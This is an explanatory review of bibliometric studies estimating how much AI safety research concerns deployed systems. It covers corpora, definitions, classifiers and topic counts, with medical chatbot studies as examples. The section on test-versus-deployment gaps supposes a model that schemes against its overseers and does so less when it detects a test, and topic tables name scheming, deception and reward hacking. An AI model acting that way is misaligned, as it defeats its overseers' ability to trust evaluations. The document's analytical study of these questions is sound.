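# How much AI safety research studies deployed systems

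## What the studies count, and why their figures differ

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Researchers do much of this work in laboratories, where they train, probe and test models under conditions they set. Some of it concerns deployed systems, meaning models in real use together with the software, safeguards, users and setting around them. Several groups have tried to measure how much of the research concerns deployed systems. They use bibliometric studies, which count and classify publications to describe a field.

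*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) puts the share of safety papers that draw on deployed systems at 0.8%, while *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly 15–35% for one branch of the field, testing and evaluation. Both figures may be correct as counts, because they cover different papers and use different definitions of "deployed".

### A medical chatbot, alone and in use

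A chatbot that gives medical advice, for example, is built around a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. A company turns the model into a product by writing standing instructions, adding filters that block some answers, and perhaps connecting it to a library of clinical guidelines. A clinic then offers the product to patients, and clinic staff may or may not read the chatbot's answers.

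The model alone is the easiest of these to study, since a researcher only has to send it questions and score the answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team rated 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The team judged between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers problematic, depending on the chatbot. These percentages don't measure what people would have done after reading the answers.

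*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models identify medical conditions on their own with how well people do when using them. Given ten medical scenarios directly, three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The team then asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through the same scenarios, some with one of the models and others with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, and people without one did better. Two problems in the transcripts may explain why people with a model did so much worse than the models alone. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users also often dropped correct suggestions that the model had made.

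The same team checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the failure. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20%. Tests in which another language model played the patient were little better. The participants were acting out written scenarios and the models all date from 2024, so the size of the gap may be different for sick people using newer chatbots.

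*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole product, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases with 16 variants each. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised a visit within 24–48 hours instead of the emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two underlying emergencies, and 28 of the 33 errors came from one of them, an asthma attack. The researchers also checked a safeguard, a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, and in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. A test of the bare model would have missed this because the banner is part of the product.

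The product can also improve on the model. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 US adults talk either to an assistant with a structured procedure for preparing for a doctor's visit or to a chatbot with minimal instructions, both running on the same model. The structured assistant's replies fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the plain chatbot. A product can also be less safe than the model company's own app if an outside developer builds less around the model. Strauss and colleagues point out that much of the protection in the company's app may be missing when outsiders reach the model through its programming interface.

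Evidence from a clinic takes longer and costs more to gather. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston practice chatted with a Google medical chatbot before urgent care appointments. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' charts and found that the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The setting was still more controlled than ordinary use, because the physician corrected errors with the patient straight afterwards and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

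*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) came closer to routine care. It studied a tool used by clinicians instead of patients, which checks the clinicians' notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The newer tool's effect grew once the clinics began to promote it actively. Neither fact could be learned from a score on a medical exam. Staff at OpenAI, which supplied the model, and at the clinic operator wrote the study, so an outside replication would be useful.

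### Which claims the evidence can carry

A model-level claim is about what a model does on given inputs or tests. A deployment-level claim is about how safe or harmful a system is in the setting where people use it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the two apart in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything the developer builds around it and C is the context, including the users, the task and the human oversight. For example, two clinical products could use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. M is the same in both products but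 B differs, so B cannot be inferred from M alone unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

The effect of S depends on the model, so the two have to be tested together rather than studied separately and added up. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions, which were meant to help users check an answer. The instructions raised one model's score to the top of the scale and made no measurable difference to another's.

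*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) expresses the gap between test and deployment as ED = P_T − P_D, where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs under test and P_D is how often it occurs in deployment. In a hypothetical example, a model schemes, that is, works covertly against its overseers, in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will do so in at most 10% of cases in deployment. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in situations that look like tests, then ED is −0.20 and P_D is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result is under 10%. Such a test does establish that the model can scheme under the conditions observed, and that alone may justify a warning, but estimating how often it schemes in deployment requires evidence from deployment.

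Bad results at a lower level predict results at higher levels more reliably than good ones do, but not perfectly. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a tool that misses emergencies in tidy written cases is unlikely to do better with the partial accounts real people give. That seems right for an app that patients use without a clinician, but in a clinic, a nurse might catch the mistake.

Bibliometric studies often divide research by stage instead. Pre-deployment research is work on training, aligning, interpreting or testing a model before release, and post-deployment research is work on how a system behaves, or what effects it has, once people use it. The two divisions overlap but are not the same. The ChatGPT Health test examined a product that already had millions of users but involved no patients, so a count based on release date would include it and a count that required evidence from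 patients would not. The reverse is true of the Boston study, which involved real patients but a system still under trial.

### The border with AI ethics

The boundary of AI safety research can be disputed. The closest field is AI ethics research, which studies the harms AI causes people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the two fields to separate traditions. Safety researchers have mostly asked whether a system will pursue the goals its makers intend, work reliably in unfamiliar conditions and stay under human control, often with catastrophic risks in mind. Ethics researchers have asked whether systems treat people fairly, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and whether the people affected can find out how a decision was made.

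Suppose a paper shows that a medical chatbot gives worse advice to patients who write in African American English. Silva would normally class the paper as ethics and leave it out of the count of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University would ordinarily count it, because its definition of safety research covers undesired bias.

Excluding ethics papers can change a percentage a good deal, because ethics research is a large field. Of the 6,442 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected from the two fields, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both. By Silva's figures, ethics papers also draw on deployed systems several times as often as safety papers do. Excluding them therefore removes a large share of all the papers and an even larger share of those on real use.

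### How papers become a percentage

A study's figure depends on its definition of safety and, before that, on its corpus, the set of papers it counts. Silva took the main-track papers of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A corpus like this would leave out the chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues, however relevant, because it appeared in a medical journal. Strauss and colleagues took papers with at least one author at one of five AI companies or six American universities. Their corpus includes research that companies publish only on their own websites, but excludes the work of most academics worldwide.

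"Deployed" then needs a definition that someone can apply to a paper. It might refer to the paper's subject (medicine, say), the thing being tested (a released product) or the evidence (records of what happened to patients). A paper's purpose is a poor guide, because nearly all safety research aims at systems that will work safely in the world; ETO even includes real-world deployment in its definition of the field. Using real data doesn't show that a system was deployed, either. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of 187 studies, found that 45 (24.1%) had tested models on real patient data, but a researcher can run old patient records through a model that no clinic has ever used.

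The choice of denominator can affect a study's figure more than anything else. Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Any group of those safety papers is therefore about eight times as large a share of the 1,178 as it is of the full 9,439.

The last step is coding, in which a person or a language model assigns each paper to categories by written rules. Coders of large corpora usually work from titles and abstracts, which may omit where the data came from. Reading the full paper does not always help, since 48 of the 187 studies in the ophthalmology review gave too little detail for the reviewers to identify the kind of data used.

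### The same hundred papers, counted three ways

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. In a corpus of 100 papers on language models, 25 are safety papers. Two of the 25 use evidence from live use: one follows patients who consulted a medical chatbot, and the other analyses a clinic's records of the chatbot's errors. Three more use written test cases to evaluate a chatbot already on the market. The remaining 20 study models in the laboratory.

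| Papers that count as "deployed" | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 safety papers with evidence from live use | all 100 papers | 2% |
| the same 2 papers | 25 safety papers | 8% |
| those 2, plus 3 that test a released product | 25 safety papers | 20% |

The 2% and 8% figures have the same numerator but different divisors. The 8% and 20% figures are both out of 25, but the 20% uses a broader definition of "deployed". All three are accurate, but they measure different things. The 8% and 20% figures show how safety researchers divide their attention. The 2% mostly reflects how small safety research is within the corpus, so it would be wrong to report it as "only 2% of safety research".

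Now suppose that 15 of the other 75 papers are ethics papers, and that 5 of these draw on evidence from live use. Someone who counts ethics as part of safety would find 7 such papers out of 40, or 17.5%, compared with 8% under the narrower definition.

Coding errors matter more when the counts are this small. If the abstract of the error-records paper never mentions the clinic, a coder who reads only abstracts will probably classify the paper as laboratory work. Misclassifying that one paper out of a hundred would lower the 8% to 4%.

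## Choosing the papers: what counts as AI safety research

No ready-made list of AI safety papers exists. ETO points out that the field has no authoritative journal and that the main research repositories have no category for it. Bibliometric studies therefore search databases for keywords, collect the work of organisations and authors known for safety research, or have a language model read the title and abstract of every paper at certain conferences. Several combine two of these methods.

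Each method can collect papers that don't belong in the corpus and miss papers that do. Precision is the share of collected papers that belong, and recall is the share of all the papers that belong that the method collects. A researcher can check precision fairly easily by reading a sample of the collected papers. Recall is harder to check because it also depends on the relevant papers that the method missed.

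In a count of work on deployed systems, missing relevant papers is probably a bigger worry than including irrelevant ones. Doctors who study a chatbot in their own clinic may use different words, work for different organisations and publish in different places from people who train models. A search built around the habits of AI researchers can easily miss the doctors' papers.

### Keyword searches

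*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) is an early count of the field based on keyword searches. It treats safety broadly, as how to make AI safe for humans, and includes AI ethics and AI policy alongside technical research. The researchers wrote a search query for each of 11 topics, including fairness, privacy and value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people value). They adjusted the queries in Scopus, a database of academic publications, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then ran them in Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019.

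They found that research activity had risen significantly since 2015. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, contributed most to the growth. Papers on AI policy were rare until 2018. There were also few papers on some topics that safety researchers associate with more advanced systems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and interruptibility, which concerns whether people can safely stop a system while it is running.

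The 90% figure measures precision. Juric and colleagues gave no figure for recall, and they list over- and underestimation by the queries among their limitations. They also left out some topics, such as verifiability, because they couldn't write a query that returned clean results.

The corpus also seems to have been very broad. *Expert Systems with Applications* supplied more of the technical papers than any other journal, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems", an older technique for reasoning with vague categories, as a keyword. Many of these papers probably matched the query on interpretability. Few of them would count as AI safety to someone who thinks of the field as research on systems that might escape human control.

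Roytburg and Miller tested how well keywords identify papers on AI safety and ethics. They drew 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and tried them on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety. The ethics keywords did worse on both counts, matching 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the others. The false matches are unsurprising, since the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in many papers that aren't about safety.

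The 90.67% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. Papers that those surveys don't mention may use other terms, and the test couldn't measure how many of them the keywords would miss.

Roytburg and Miller's main analysis also used keywords to assign papers to fields. A paper that matched at least one keyword from both the safety list and the ethics list counted as mixed. The ethics list has a group of phrases for areas of application, such as "AI in healthcare" and "AI in education", but the safety list has no such group. A paper on guardrails for a hospital chatbot that matched two safety keywords could therefore be left out of the pure safety group because it mentioned "AI in healthcare" once.

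### Lists of organisations and authors

Starting from a list of people and institutions avoids the problem of vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used lists to map 3,550 safety and ethics papers. For ethics, it collected 1,770 papers from the proceedings since 2018 of the field's two largest conferences, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

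The researchers knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they began with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 by hand from the publications of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, research nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In their map, only the ethics papers used words such as "injustice" and "recourse", and only the safety papers covered catastrophic risks or backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Researchers in both fields were concerned about transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Even so, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh judged that 95.4% of the papers neither engaged seriously with the other field nor combined its concerns with their own.

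Part of the contrast follows from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the corpus. They labeled papers as ethics based on the conference, so a FAccT paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) counts as ethics, although a similar paper from a safety lab counts as safety. The two halves are nearly equal in size because of how many papers they collected from each side, so the split doesn't measure how large safety research is compared with ethics.

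A list of researchers is useful for finding recent work that has not reached a journal, but it misses work by anyone not on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their names from earlier surveys and acknowledge that this may have biased the selection. They also excluded papers tied to one area of application, such as safe AI for electrical grids. That exclusion makes sense for a map of general research problems, but not for a count of work on deployed systems, which are nearly always used in a particular area. A study of a chatbot's errors in one hospital could be left out both because it has no author on the list and because it is about medicine.

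Roytburg and Miller's network analysis suggests that trying to repair a list by following its authors to their co-authors would mostly bring in more of the same community. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the corpus, 83.1% of co-authorship connections were between people in the same group. This was significantly higher than in networks with the labels shuffled or the connections rewired at random.

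Other results from the same network suggest a weaker divide. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields, but this is weak evidence of a fragile link because the figure was 52.9% even when the labels were shuffled. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety pairs, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs could reach each other, so a typical ethics author was slightly easier to reach from a safety author than from another ethics author. The two communities are connected, but they are separate enough to make following a chain of co-authors a poor sampling method.

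### Classification by a language model

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can take context into account. Silva gives the example of "alignment", which may refer to human values or to lining up two images. But the model applies whatever definition the researcher writes into its instructions, so a small change in wording can change which papers are selected.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference series for keywords and found 11,831 matches. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep only the papers whose main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442. This step kept 602 of the 613 keyword matches from ICLR, a machine learning conference, but only 2,156 of the 6,174 from the language processing conferences.

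Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113, a good result for precision. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check could not show which relevant papers the keywords had missed.

The instructions matter especially for studies of deployed systems. Roytburg and Miller told the model to reject a paper if it was "merely an *application* of AI to another domain". This was presumably meant to exclude papers such as those that use AI to predict floods. But a model given only a title and abstract might also reject a study of how nurses use a diagnostic chatbot, because the abstract would be mostly about nursing.

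Silva had a model classify the titles and abstracts of all 69,290 papers from the ten conferences instead of searching for keywords, so papers didn't need to contain a particular phrase to be found. To miss fewer relevant papers, Silva also told the model to keep doubtful ones for a second, closer reading. The method still misses papers published outside the ten conferences.

ETO worked on a much larger scale, with a smaller and cheaper kind of model. Staff at its parent centre at Georgetown first labelled a set of articles by hand according to a written definition. ETO then wrote simple rules for guessing whether an article was about safety from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. It used these rules together to give rough labels to a larger set of articles, trained a classifier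 on those labels, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database. This dataset covers journals and many other sources that a conference corpus leaves out, but its labels are rougher, and ETO describes its numbers as estimates.

### Safety research defined by its aim

ETO's definition is the most likely to mislead readers interested in deployment. ETO defines safety research as work focused on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, "when deployed in real-world conditions". That phrase describes the aim of the research, so a paper can qualify without studying a deployed system.

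ETO's list of safety topics includes robustness, explainability, reward specification and alignment with human values, all of which researchers can study without a deployed system. For example, if a team adds noise to a standard set of photographs and trains a program to recognise the objects in them, the paper would ordinarily qualify as robustness research, even if nobody ever uses the program outside the laboratory.

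The list does include some topics closer to real use, such as testing systems in the environments where they will operate and training the people who use them. But the definition leaves out some research on the effects of deployment. It covers side effects only if they follow directly from what a system does, so ETO would exclude an article on how widespread AI use might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. ETO's totals therefore combine laboratory research with only some of the research on systems in use.

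ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 AI safety articles were published from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 315% over those years. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of Chinese research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023 and 312% growth in annual output. The share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole also grew.

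The 2% is the share of AI research that concerns safety, not the share that examines deployed systems. Differences between editions of ETO's figures are also unreliable evidence of a trend. The 2018–2023 edition attributed 30% of safety articles, or roughly 13,500, to American organisations. The data page for 2019–2024, ETO's *AI safety*, lists only 11,829 American articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. Moving the period forward a year replaces 2018 with 2024, and the same page shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The American count should therefore have risen, so ETO has probably changed its data or its classifier. Missing information about authors' employers, which ETO mentions as a problem, may explain some of the fall.

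ETO's *Documentation* identifies two larger gaps. The figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, and they exclude research that was never made public, including commercial research. They would therefore omit a company's private study of how its own product fails, which a count of deployment research should include.

Silva used a much narrower definition than ETO but found a higher percentage of safety papers. Silva confirmed 2,182 at the ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, which is 3.1% of the corpus, compared with ETO's 2%. The two studies cover different periods and also draw on different kinds of publications. ETO's total includes AI articles of every kind, a great many of them from journals that publish little on safety, while Silva's total consists of papers from conferences where safety research has become popular.

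### The same papers under two definitions

Silva measured how much two studies can differ in classifying the same papers. Roytburg and Miller had released their data, which included 5,446 papers from conferences that Silva also covered. Silva matched 4,317 of these by title. The rest may include workshop papers, which Roytburg and Miller collected and Silva did not. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of the matched papers as safety, not counting a separate group on explainability.

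Silva's model put barely a quarter of those 1,882 papers in its own safety class. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Silva's class | Share | Papers | What the class covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 | aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 583 | robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models |
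| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 | papers with no safety, ethics or reliability focus |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 | harms to people and groups, including bias and loss of privacy |

Roytburg and Miller count 583 papers as safety that Silva classes as reliability, because they define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller follow an older and broader agenda, in which a system is unsafe if it fails on unfamiliar inputs or can't estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Silva follows the frameworks that leading AI companies publish, which focus on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller would count a paper on making an image classifier robust to fog as safety, while Silva would count it as reliability. Both would count a paper on attacking a large language model as safety. If Silva's reliability class counted as safety, the overlap would rise from 514 papers to 1,097,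 or 58.3%.

The 604 general machine learning papers are harder to classify. Silva says they use safety vocabulary in another sense, and gives conservative reinforcement learning as an example. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and conservative methods discourage it from choosing actions it has little information about. Silva treats this as ordinary machine learning. But safe exploration, which means avoiding disastrous mistakes while learning, has been on lists of safety problems for years, and Juric and colleagues gave it its own query. Roytburg and Miller's filters probably should have removed some of the 604, and others could probably be reasonably classed either way, but the comparison doesn't show which are which.

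The 181 ethics papers fall between AI safety and AI ethics. They probably include work on social bias and explanations meant for the people affected by a decision, which Silva also classes as ethics.

Of the 4,317 matched papers, Silva's model classed about 678 as safety, and 514 of those, or 76%, were also in Roytburg and Miller's broader safety category. The two studies also agree well on ethics, with Silva's model giving that label to 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics. Neither comparison includes papers that Roytburg and Miller had already excluded by keyword, so the true overlap between the two versions of safety research may be smaller.

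Another reason to treat 27.3% as generous is that the comparison uses the classes from Silva's first reading, when the model was supposed to keep doubtful papers. On the second reading, Silva dropped 31% of all the papers first classed as safety. If the same share of the 514 were dropped, about 350 would remain, although papers that two studies independently class as safety are probably clearer cases than most.

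Definitions like these can raise or lower the share of work on deployed systems. Suppose that 20 of the 1,882 papers, or 1.1%, used evidence from real use. Under the narrower definition, the share would be 3.9% if all 20 were among the 514 papers included, and 0.4% if only two were.

Silva's class descriptions assign robustness and explanation work on "narrow or deployed models" to reliability, and describe ethics as usually concerning systems "deployed or deployable today". The description of the safety class has no comparable mention of deployment. A paper about a system in use is therefore more likely to be classed outside safety than a paper about a laboratory model, so some of the low share of research on deployed systems that Silva reports for safety must come from the definition. Silva set out to measure the kind of safety research that company frameworks recognise, so this doesn't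 make the number wrong, but it is not an estimate for safety research in the broader sense that ETO or Roytburg and Miller use.

### What a conference corpus leaves out

Conference proceedings are complete, dated and easy to download, but a sample drawn only from them would miss much of the literature. In Juric and colleagues' corpus, 47.71% of the documents were conference papers and 39.89% were journal articles. The balance may have shifted since 2019, but journals remain the usual outlet for medicine, law and much of social science, whose researchers are the most likely to study AI in hospitals, courts and schools. Leaving journals out therefore probably lowers the share of sampled papers that study deployed systems.

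The choice of conferences has a similar effect. Neither Silva nor Roytburg and Miller included a conference on human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Roytburg and Miller did include one on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which Silva left out.

Silva also excluded workshops, the Findings series, and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. The Findings series publishes papers that language processing conferences accept outside their main programmes, and researchers often publish new tests of models in the special tracks. Leaving out the benchmark tracks may slightly raise the share of deployment work, because most benchmarks test models outside real use. The effect of leaving out workshops is harder to guess, because the early and small studies they attract could include first reports from a clinic as easily as new laboratory methods.

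Deciding whether to include preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of peer review, is harder. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the latest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, so a corpus without them is incomplete and out of date. They included preprints but left out blog posts, which usually lack the standard information that a bibliometric study needs. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because nobody has reviewed them, many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice, and collection has no obvious stopping point. Carefully matching titles can prevent most double counting, but the lack of a boundary makes it hard to report a percentage.

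Company reports may contain evidence about how people use AI systems that outsiders cannot collect, but a corpus of conference papers will rarely include these reports. Some research is never published. Juric and colleagues mention, for example, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, had decided not to publish most of its work.

Missing sources can also distort a trend. In Roytburg and Miller's corpus, the number of safety and ethics papers rises from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and then falls to 1,275 in 2025. The 2025 count is incomplete because the databases they used did not yet include that year's proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences.

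No study has yet measured how much these omissions change the share of work on deployed systems. Silva plans to add journals and workshops and to reclassify a sample of papers using their full texts, which would allow a direct comparison with the conference figures.

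## Sorting the papers by topic: what AI safety research is about

After choosing papers for a study, researchers can sort them by topic. The title and abstract usually show what problem a paper addresses, so it is easier to count papers by topic than to count those that study deployed systems. A paper's topic is often a poor guide to whether it studies a deployed system, because interpretability papers can concern products and monitoring papers can concern laboratory models. Topic counts still show what safety researchers work on and can be used to test some common claims about the field.

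### Three machine learning conferences, 2019–2026

A public tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS provides one detailed count. Its creators used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted for the conferences' main programmes from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper was placed in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

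The safety class covers work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. This is close to Silva's narrow definition. A paper on why chatbots invent facts, or on bias in a hiring tool, would normally fall into another class.

| Conference year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
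| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Over the whole period, the tracker found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. For 2020–2025, the years Silva studied, the tracker's counts give 3.2%, close to Silva's 3.1%, although Silva's corpus included seven other conferences. Three quarters of the tracker's safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the topic counts below mostly describe recent research. Each topic's share is calculated from the tracker's counts.

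| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers | What the work usually involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | finding out how a model arrives at its output |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | training a model to behave as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | making a model withstand inputs designed to mislead it |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | attacking or probing a system to find its failures |
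| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | building filters and other protections against misuse |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | testing whether a model could help cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | watching a system's behaviour or reasoning for signs of trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | studying risks from AI systems that interact |
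| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | studying models that mislead or work against their overseers |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | developing mathematical theories of goal-directed systems |
| Six smaller topics | 53 | 2.3% | policy, control of untrusted models, forecasting and others |

Interpretability and alignment training account for nearly half of the papers, and the six largest topics for 88.5%. Some topics overlap. A paper about a new jailbreak and training a model to resist it could go under red-teaming, adversarial robustness or safeguards, but it gets only one label in the tracker. So the combined share of those three topics, 33.6%, is probably more reliable than any of their separate shares.

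The mix of topics has also changed. According to the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's corpus, however, interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement, since Silva doesn't count robustness work on narrow models as safety research. The early figures also come from very few papers (26 in the tracker for 2020 and about 35 in Silva's corpus), so labeling a handful of them differently could change which topic came first.

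The tracker leaves out workshops, preprints that never reached these conferences, company reports and blog posts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes an informal database that gives some idea of how much safety research lies beyond the three conferences. Its creator began with about 350 safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then kept about 3,000 that it confidently classified as being about safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

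That is well above the tracker's total for a similar period, although the two counts use different definitions and nobody has measured their overlap. The citation rule also favours the existing safety community, much as a list of authors does.

### Peer-reviewed papers up to 2023

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an older and smaller review, looked beyond the machine learning conferences. It analysed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later included in their larger map of safety and ethics research. They found 2,666 papers by searching Web of Science and Scopus, which index many disciplines, and 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts, they kept about one in seven.

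The search was meant to cover the whole life of an AI system, from design to removal from service. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and at least one term from four lists, one for each stage. But the deployment list included "data" and "train" as well as "deploy", and the design list included "model" and "system". Almost any machine learning paper would contain one of these words, so the search terms don't show how many of the 383 papers concern systems in use.

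Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms tended to occur together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. The largest covered the motivations for safety research, with terms about people, health, society, trust and accountability. Another covered safe reinforcement learning, mainly how to keep an agent within set limits while it learns. The other two covered supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and adversarial attacks and defences.

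These clusters can't be converted into shares of papers because they group words, and one paper can contribute words to several clusters. For example, an abstract might open with the danger AI poses to hospital patients, then describe an algorithm tested on a standard set of images. Its opening would contribute to the cluster on people and health even though no hospital took part in the research.

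The review also sorted papers by the risk they addressed. The largest of its eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples and corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward. Noise probably ranked first partly because the review searched for the word "robust", which statisticians and engineers use often. The tracker would class much of this work as reliability instead of safety, which partly explains why the field looks so different in the two counts.

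The papers also divide into applied work, whose main conclusions rest on empirical evidence, and theoretical work, whose main conclusions rest on proofs, philosophical argument, literature reviews or frameworks untested with data. The most common method was applied algorithms, which researchers develop and then test, often on standard datasets. Roughly 10% of the papers, or about 38, offered theoretical algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment.

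"Applied" therefore doesn't mean "in use". Most of the reinforcement learning studies tested their methods in simulated environments. According to the review, real-world testing of embodied systems, such as robots, was relatively limited despite its potential importance. The review gives no percentage, and the remark does not cover chatbots or other software without a body. The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so research on chatbot products had had little time to pass peer review. Like the later map, the review left out papers tied to a single area of application, which makes it even less informative about deployment.

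### What companies publish

Companies can see most closely how people use their products, so we might expect their publications to contain more deployment research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They reviewed the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They read the title and abstract of each relevant paper, assigned it to the one category that fit best, and used a language model to check their choices.

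The final corpus contains only 80 papers, so each one accounts for more than a percentage point. The first version left out some relevant papers because of an error in the researchers' code, which they corrected in September 2024.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
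| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
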